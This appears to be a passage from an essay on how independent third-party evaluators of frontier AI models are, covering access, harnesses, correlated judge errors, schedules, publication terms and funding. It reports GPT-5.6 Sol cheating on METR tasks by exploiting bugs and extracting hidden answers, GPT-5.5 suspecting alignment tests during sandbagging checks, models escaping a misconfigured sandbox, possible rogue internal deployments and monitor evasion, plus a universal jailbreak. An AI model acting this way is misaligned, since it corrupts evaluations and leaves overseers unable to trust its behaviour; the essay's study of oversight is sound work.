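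Anthropic has given METR more documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared unredacted drafts, its own internal review, and samples from its alignment assessment. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and that it interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Its access was still unusually good, but the study measured the pace of research, so that access is little evidence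 of how well anyone can inspect a model's goals.

Apollo Research tests models for deception. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to reasoning text since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also lists scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do, among the subjects it asks outsiders to evaluate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Intermetrics, despite its other constraints, ran its tools on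 copies of the actual flight software. If an evaluator tests a different version from the one the public receives, its findings may not apply to the version people use.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the least publicly documented access of the four. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI renegotiated its agreements with the department to allow government testing before release. Early testing gives a developer time to fix what the testers find, but the testers may still only be able to query the model, without seeing its reasoning text or training records.

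An evaluator does not need a company's permission to study a model whose weights anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, three of which had no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models with downloadable weights, so METR could have studied their internals as closely as it liked. But downloading a model does not provide its training environments or incident records, and the most capable American models cannot be downloaded.

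### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for describing what an audit can establish, given how much the auditors see. They call its four steps AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of one system, run remotely; reasoning text; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
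| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews, more of each model's raw output | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; weights of every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
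| 4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |

They thought level 1 was achievable in January 2026 and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and wanted the most advanced developers to adopt it soon. They wrote that with enough investment, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo.

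METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol looks like level 1 on this scale. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had several features of level 2, such as interviews and data on computing power, but covered a narrower subject than a level 2 audit would.

The scale mainly measures how well an audit would withstand a company that withheld information or lied. Technical independence addresses a different weakness, which is that an honest company and an honest auditor can both misread the evidence even when the company shares everything. An audit team could reach level 3 with access to all the weights and still interpret them using the developer's own software and ideas. Brundage and colleagues ask for several teams with "no shared dependencies" only at level 4.

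### Whose tools?

A frontier model working on a long task depends on a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and controls whether it can retry a failed step. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is mostly about this software. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a session as it grows. More computing can also improve results. In one AISI exercise, letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still improving at the highest setting.

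OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to match the harness to the claim they are testing. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the strongest harness that a capable user might build. To compare models, they should use the same harness or fixed set of harnesses for all of them. To test safeguards, they should give the attacker the tools a real attacker would have. Reports should describe these choices and explain how the evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, and memorized answers.

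The company also asks anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This raises the National Research Council's concern about checkers who share the developers' tools. But Codex is only a minimum, and evaluators can inspect its command-line version, which is open source. They can also run the same tasks in Codex and in their own harness, then investigate any difference.

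Tools that evaluators build themselves can also fail. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a firm that tests its models' hacking skills, had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and that models had reached the public internet from it. A new test environment doesn't have the long record of use that would justify IEEE's exemption for established tools.

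The model itself may also attack the test, which no guidance program ever did. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and used forbidden shortcuts more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated such runs:

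| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those runs out | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement of ability. But the cheating is more useful than the score as evidence about the model's goals, because it shows what the model did when it could either solve the problem or get credit without solving it. METR cautioned that the wording of instructions can also influence how often a model cheats.

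OpenAI's guidance covers claims about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. The footnote adds that a harness supporting longer tasks may change which unintended behavior appears. That seems right, since a model that retains nothing between steps has little opportunity to carry out a plan.

### Why separate organizations can miss the same faults

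Suppose a model has 1,000 faults, and its developer and an outside evaluator each miss 100 of them. If the evaluator's misses are unrelated to the developer's, the evaluator will miss 10 of the 100 that the developer missed, and 1 percent of the original faults will remain. But if the evaluator misses 60 of those 100, 6 percent will remain.

The evaluator is equally good overall in both cases. In the second, it misses only 40 of the 900 faults that the developer caught, so a trial on known faults would put its detection rate at almost 96 percent, but it finds only 40 percent of the faults that the developer missed. A fairer trial would use faults planted by somebody else. A much weaker evaluator that missed 30 percent of all faults, independently of the developer, would leave only 3 percent of all faults undetected.

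Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With both miss rates at 10 percent, the formula becomes 1 percent plus 9 percent times ρ. The evaluator who leaves 6 percent undetected therefore has a correlation of about 0.56 with the developer.

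Software engineers once hoped that failures in separately written programs would be nearly uncorrelated. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, the versions run together, and the majority answer wins. The Shuttle's separately written backup software was based on a similar hope. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. According to Ganssle, programmers at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification, and each version was run on a million tests.

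*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that although the individual versions were extremely reliable, more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. This is probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people can make the same mistake without copying each other.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had used. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and they answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never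 fail.

An evaluator does a different job from a developer, so their misses might overlap less than those of 27 programmers solving the same problem. But many evaluators now use language models to grade other models' behavior, because people cannot read all of it, and there the evidence of overlap is strong:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 items and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. It did no better than its best member in any meaningful way.
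- *SynthAVE* (2026), on labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt, worth about 2.6 independent judges. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This panel did outperform each of its members.
- Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.
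- Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Adding more judges does not solve this. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, averaging removes the errors that judges make separately but leaves the ones they all make.

Choosing a judge from another company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a different kind of probe it rose slightly. They concluded that accuracy matters more than family. That may not hold for better checkers, because chance overlap shrinks quickly as miss rates fall. If two checkers each missed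 10 percent of false claims and their errors had the same correlations, switching families would cut the share both missed from about 4.2 to 3.3 percent, a reduction of about one-fifth.

These studies used questions with recorded answers, some of which may be wrong or disputed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar errors even across two different kinds of AI judge, but could not separate shared training from other causes, including disagreement among the human raters. So the correlations probably somewhat overstate how much models share blind spots, and nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for faults in a model's goals. Still, an evaluator takes an avoidable risk by using the developer's model to read transcripts that the same model has already passed.

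### When a model recognizes the test

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It created situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but this is less reassuring than it looks. According to OpenAI, in 52 percent of those runs the model's reasoning text showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the otherwise similar runs without the threat.

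So a current model can suspect a test about half the time in one scenario and apparently never in another. GPT-5.5 may still have had suspicions in the second scenario that it didn't write down. The 52 percent rate makes the model's good behavior weaker evidence than the score alone would be, though it doesn't show that the model behaved well because it was suspicious. Only people with the reasoning text could have known that the evidence was weaker.

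METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol as well. OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and shared what it found, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse faults too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to hide them.

This reasoning is awkward because both bad and good behavior can then be grounds for suspicion. It is still defensible as long as the evaluator can find out why the faults disappeared. A clean record would mean little if developers had rewarded the model whenever their monitors saw nothing wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar complaint about published alignment scores, because outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught a model to do well on those tests.

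An evaluator cannot answer that question by testing the finished model. Intermediate versions could show whether misbehavior faded gradually or vanished after one change in training, and the training environments could show what the developer had rewarded. Records of real use also help, because ordinary work gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. METR acknowledged that confirming whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deeper access to a developer's internal systems than a traditional pre-release check provides.

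### Checking only against the developer's specification

An evaluator with perfect access could still ask too narrow a question. Suppose a specification required a model to follow the instructions of the business using it unless they were illegal, but didn't mention that business's customers. The business asks the model to steer people away from canceling their subscriptions, and the model does so skillfully. An evaluator measuring compliance with the specification would pass the model. The fault is in the specification, as the fault behind Endeavour's failed rendezvous was in the requirements.

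Even compliance is hard to measure for an AI model. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An instruction such as "be honest" needs far more interpretation than a requirement that specifies a variable's precision. An evaluator that takes its interpretation from the developer will repeat the developer's misunderstandings, even if it uses its own staff and tools.

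Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria instead of confirming the ones a company selected. The auditors would compare a company's systems with regulations and industry practice as well as with its own policies. They would also consider harms that may not violate any specification, such as people becoming addicted to an AI system.

That is closer to validation, but NASA's checkers had a clearer goal to check against. A lander has a mission, and the people who pay for it largely agree on what success would be. A general-purpose model has hundreds of millions of users who want different things from it, and some of what they want harms other people. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a model serves the public, even if neither has made a technical mistake.

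Evaluators can at least report violations of the specification separately from harm that the specification allows. The developer can try to correct a violation through further training, but would need to change the specification to address harm it allows. If a report mixes the two, the developer can dismiss the allowed harm by pointing out that the model complied.

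## Who decides what an AI evaluator tests and who sees the results?

An evaluator with its own staff, ideas and tools still lacks managerial independence if it cannot choose what it tests or publish what it finds. The National Research Council's committee reserved four decisions for the checkers: what to examine, which methods to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to act on. When outsiders assess frontier models, the developer usually makes or shares most of these decisions.

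Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. The contracts were usually confidential and differed between assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, regards much of this as normal. It says developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

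### What to examine

Anyone can study a model after its release, but an evaluator needs an invitation to study one earlier. These invitations have been irregular. METR's list of model evaluations shows no Anthropic model between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. During that gap, METR published reviews of three reports in which Anthropic had assessed its own risks.

A review of this kind lets the developer choose the question. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but could not collect evidence of their own.

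An evaluator with access to the model has more choice about what to test. In June 2026, METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thought limited capability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. METR presented this as its own judgment, so OpenAI was not necessarily responsible for the lack of tests of the model's goals.

The National Research Council distinguished three levels of checking. Comprehensive checking covers the whole system in depth, focused checking covers a few critical functions, and limited checking does little more than confirm that the software meets minimal standards. Most assessments of frontier models are focused or limited. According to Brundage and colleagues, these assessments concentrate on the models and pay little attention to a company's safety culture or how it manages risk. A company could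 therefore pass every test even if its managers ignore warnings from staff.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks still largely missed the risks of this internal use.

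METR started to fill this gap two months later. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so the schedule did not depend on release dates. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made the deployment highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

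This greatly improved coverage, and METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. But METR presumably had to rely on each company to identify its most capable model, and any company can refuse to take part in another round.

### Methods and schedule

Evaluators have the most freedom over methods. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of software tasks and decided for itself how to count the model's cheating. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders choose their own methods in what it calls open-ended assessments. But in a confirmatory assessment, they examine the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing the tests' design, or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

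A developer can rule out most methods through the kind of assessment it asks for, without forbidding any of them. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing a test's design cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

AI developers have much more control over the evaluation schedule than NASA's mission developers do. The National Research Council let checkers time their work only within the system's overall schedule, so a launch date could constrain NASA's checkers too. But NASA's checkers start while a mission is still a concept, whereas a pre-release AI evaluator usually receives a model that is almost finished.

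Thorough evaluation also takes up much of the time between model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. They put a rapid audit at six to eight weeks, which is 38 to 51 percent of that interval. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic would have taken 70 percent of it.

Brundage and colleagues found that companies often change their systems after an assessment without giving outsiders the access they would need to update their conclusions. They propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A company that wanted a current audit would then have to invite the evaluators back, which would give them some influence over timing but no power to hold up a release.

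### Which problems to raise

NASA's checkers report a fault to the people running the project. An AI evaluator may also want to tell the public, and the developer's rights over the text then matter a great deal. Four of METR's assessments in 2026 had quite different terms:

| Assessment | What the developer could do to the text | What METR said had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models at four companies, February–March | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, or leave the exercise silently; no right to approve the report | Companies removed some interesting details; METR noted this only where it thought the detail highly relevant to risk |
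| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve it; legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

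Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR in October, and they expected later work to have different terms. A Japanese news article reports that the new arrangement gives Anthropic no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the June report for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. OpenAI apparently kept to it, but had little reason not to, because METR's findings were fairly reassuring. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

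The four-company assessment offers better evidence of pressure, even though the companies had no right to approve that report. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

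Any careful author drops weak claims, and METR stood by its conclusions, but a customer or regulator might have found a comparison between the companies especially useful. Because companies could leave silently, readers also cannot tell whether a fifth took part and then withdrew. Even without a veto, a developer still has influence over an evaluator that needs another invitation.

### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

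The redactions in November raised a different problem. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the study was about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

But outsiders needed some of the same information to check the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. According to Lorica, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

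METR was able to publish a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

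METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimate. Anthropic's doubt was the more important omission, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed it out.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that it was too early to rely on outsiders to "verify" or "audit" AI companies' safety. A financial auditor can publish an opinion without also publishing the client's accounts, partly because auditing has established rules for reaching one. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, so other researchers need the evidence as well as the verdict to argue about the methods and improve them.

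Anthropic replies that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them share their reasoned conclusions. Security is a reasonable concern, as METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

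Secrecy also limits review inside the evaluator. METR (2026) allows only the researchers directly involved to know the details of a non-public model, which they refer to by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it means most of their colleagues cannot question their interpretation.

### Who hears first?

The National Research Council wanted checkers to present their findings to the developers and to management at the same time. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to management is the board and senior executives, though the public and regulators also have an interest in the findings.

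In practice, the developer usually sees the results first. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before publishing its evaluation. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted from the published version, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about the interim report. Sato said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, but the context about the interim report might have helped readers judge what effect the early notice had.

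In the four-company assessment, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR sent all four a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date. The draft was a notice rather than a request for approval, but METR made minor edits in response to comments.

Early notice lets the developer correct factual errors and repair a dangerous weakness before attackers read about it. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a formal opportunity to correct facts while protecting the auditors' conclusions from its influence. They would also send the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, even if the public received only a summary. This arrangement would be close to the committee's rule if the board received the first draft on the same day as the team that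 built the model.

### Which forms of IV&V do these arrangements resemble?

Anthropic ran its own tests on Claude Opus 5 before releasing it in July 2026 and found no new concerning alignment properties, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). A developer's alignment team does internal IV&V if it reports to different managers than the people who train the model, and embedded IV&V if it reports to the same managers. In both cases, the company makes all four managerial decisions and chooses what to publish.

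METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to modified IV&V, in which a separate organization does the checking but takes some direction from whoever manages development. Intermetrics checked IBM's Shuttle software but reported to NASA, whereas OpenAI both built the model and approved METR's report, so METR was less independent in this respect. But METR had more freedom to choose what to examine, because the Shuttle's software board decided which functions Intermetrics could investigate.

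A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute looks most like classical IV&V, since its managers are outside the company. But classical IV&V teams report to the customer, who can insist on seeing the finished product and refuse to accept it. A government institute that relies on a voluntary agreement has no such power, and has less control over what it examines and when. The UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

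### Would an internal audit function help?

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit departments, which are standard in banks and listed firms. The head of the department, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board and draw up a plan of what to examine, usually for the next 12 months. The board would approve the plan, so managers in charge of building or selling models would not control what gets examined.

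The auditors could work at three levels:

- Model audits would check dangerous abilities, safeguards and the quality of the company's tests. They give the most direct evidence but become outdated fastest.
- System audits would examine controls around the model, such as monitoring, security and the response to incidents.
- Governance audits would look at who decides on a release, what information they receive, and whether anyone can overrule them.

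Governance audits cost the least but can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but failed to fix known weaknesses before attackers exploited them in 2017.

They see most promise in keeping the audit executive in-house and bringing in outside specialists for particular reviews. The executive could keep the most sensitive material inside the company and give the specialists confirmed answers about it. They cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which they say relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but weakens technical independence, because the specialists have to trust the insiders' answers.

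Under the National Research Council's definitions, an in-house audit department would do internal IV&V. It would be more independent than IBM's checkers, who had the same supervisor one level up as the programmers, because the auditors and developers would have only the board in common. But the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the auditors would share the company's culture. Some might come from the safety team and check controls they had helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period.

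The proposal would help most with models the company never releases, because staff auditors would not need a new invitation each time. Even then, Gomez and colleagues doubt that auditors could examine every version of a model that changes rapidly before release. An audit department could also check throughout the year whether the company follows its written policies. It would do little for public trust unless outsiders could see some of its findings.

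### What does an evaluator gain and risk by working closely with a developer?

The Air Force's complaint that distant checkers report late may apply even more to AI, since a developer can fix a faulty training environment more easily before using it to train the model. The Air Force also told the National Research Council's committee that its checkers had found errors everyone else would have missed, and that a capable team's mere presence encouraged developers to be careful.

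Outsiders also lack knowledge of the system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their systems deeply, while external assessors bring a fresh perspective. It suggests giving outside attackers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. But such a list might lead them to look for the same kinds of weakness as the developer did.

Two exercises in 2026 support the case for letting evaluators work closely with AI companies. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. The evaluators evidently remained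 independent enough to find faults the companies had missed.

These results may not carry over to judgments about a model's goals. A monitoring system either catches a misbehaving agent or doesn't, so the developer cannot easily persuade a visiting evaluator that a successful attack failed. There is much more room to argue about whether strange behavior is an isolated mistake or a sign of a lasting tendency, and an evaluator who works beside the model's developers will hear their explanation every day.

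Working closely with one company can also make an evaluator's comparisons unfair. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the March exercise separately from METR's four-company assessment, but METR used some of the findings in that assessment. METR therefore had evidence about Anthropic's weaknesses that it may not have had for the other companies. If METR had ranked the four, Anthropic might have looked worse because it had allowed the exercise. This potential unfairness is a better reason to avoid comparisons than a wish to stay on good terms with the companies.

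An evaluator that advises a developer may later have to judge the results of that advice. In 2025, METR recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to assess the risks of its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI responded to the recommendations. This probably improved the experiments, but it also made METR a less suitable judge of whether they were adequate. Intermetrics had a similar conflict over the Shuttle's compiler.

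Joint research raises the same issue. Apollo Research, which tests OpenAI's models for deception, worked with the company on a study of reward-seeking in July 2026. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever earns a good score, even if its users want something else. Outsiders can hardly investigate how training produces this tendency without a developer's help, so Apollo could learn more from such work than from testing finished models alone. But Apollo and OpenAI may come to rely on the same measure. If that measure misses some kinds of reward-seeking, an Apollo evaluation that uses it will miss them too, and its agreement with OpenAI's own tests will look like independent confirmation. Apollo could reduce this risk by assigning the evaluation to people who did not work on the study, preferably using another method.

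Checkers can work closely with developers without giving up managerial independence. The National Research Council noted that even classical checkers typically do so, so that their findings reach development quickly. NASA's checkers also attend project meetings, but a project that qualifies for checks needs a waiver to skip them. METR's staff at Anthropic now have a similarly close relationship with the company, but their access still depends on its consent.

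## Who pays AI evaluators, and does it change what they report?

METR depends on developers for access but says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, plus a small income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Apollo Research, which also tests OpenAI's models, charges for its work. NASA considers checkers financially independent if an organization outside the development effort controls their budget. METR meets that standard, but Apollo does not, at least for evaluations that a developer pays for.

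### How the main evaluators get their money

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August 2026, METR announced in *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. That is reasonable, since an evaluator with many donors depends less on any one of them.

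METR has become stricter about whose money it accepts. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees. METR would have excluded gifts from senior decision-makers and kept employee gifts below half of its funding, which is a very high limit. It now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

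Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate. Apollo refuses work where the payment depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer cannot reward it outside the contract.

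These rules deal with bribes better than with repeat business. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor with a fixed fee may believe that future work depends on favorable findings. They say audit firms should avoid relying heavily on any one client, and note that other industries often limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent. Few evaluators could find seven frontier developers to audit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other work.

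Governments fund a third group. AISI reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had far less money than AISI.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization. That was almost twice the total of that donor's previous four grants. Epoch is financially independent of developers, but one donor could probably seriously harm it by leaving.

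| Evaluator | Main source of money | Who could withdraw it | What developers still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Its donors | Access to unreleased models and internal records; free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Fees for evaluations | The developers it tests | The same access, and the next contract |
| AISI | The UK government | The UK government | Access before release |
| Epoch AI | Donations, including large grants from Coefficient Giving | Its donors | Access before release |

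### Shares, jobs and donors' investments

An evaluator's staff can have a financial interest in a developer even if their employer has none. Someone who owns shares in a company could lose a lot of money by reporting that its next model is too dangerous to release. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. This rule is stricter than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which would bar only the lead auditor from having direct holdings.

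Former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares quickly, because many of the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would let these people work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions if a long waiting period would exclude too many of them. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Even people who have never worked for a developer may own a small stake in one through a stock index fund, though this seems too small to influence many judgments.

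Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to regulate than those from past jobs. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they evaluated. An assessor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company now, and a register of shareholdings would not reveal that hope. AI companies' pay makes this a serious concern. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with them for researchers and that their soaring salaries limit its recruiting.

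Donors can have stakes in AI companies too. Anthropic said in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had also invested. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also donated to METR, and Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving. All three may since have sold or given away their shares. An investor in one developer might also welcome criticism of that developer's rivals.

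I suspect donors' beliefs matter more than their investments. People who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI usually think those risks are large, so an evaluator might worry about losing support if it reported that they were small. METR shows little sign of this. It raised its $71 million in the same half-year it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low.

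### What donors cannot buy

The National Research Council's definition of financial independence did not need to cover access, because NASA was the customer for the Shuttle's software and could have its contractors give Intermetrics the code. METR cannot buy equivalent access to an unreleased model, however much money it raises, because only the developer can provide it.

Brundage and colleagues describe implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize future access. Refusing fees does not remove this pressure. METR acknowledged that the pressure had influenced its assessment of four companies' internal models. AISI has much more money and the backing of a government, but it still could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

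Free use of models is partly access and partly funding. Developers give METR a significant amount of it, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes included this free use among METR's conflicting incentives. It is effectively part of METR's budget, and by NASA's test that part is not independent because the developers control it.

An evaluator with too little computing power may underestimate what a model can do, as AISI's exercise with longer runs showed. METR could use donations to pay for access to public models, but when nobody else can use a model, its developer sets both the price of access and the limit on its use.

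### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest causal evidence that auditors' terms of employment affect what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire auditors who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for the 2009 and 2010 audits of a randomly selected half of 473 factories.

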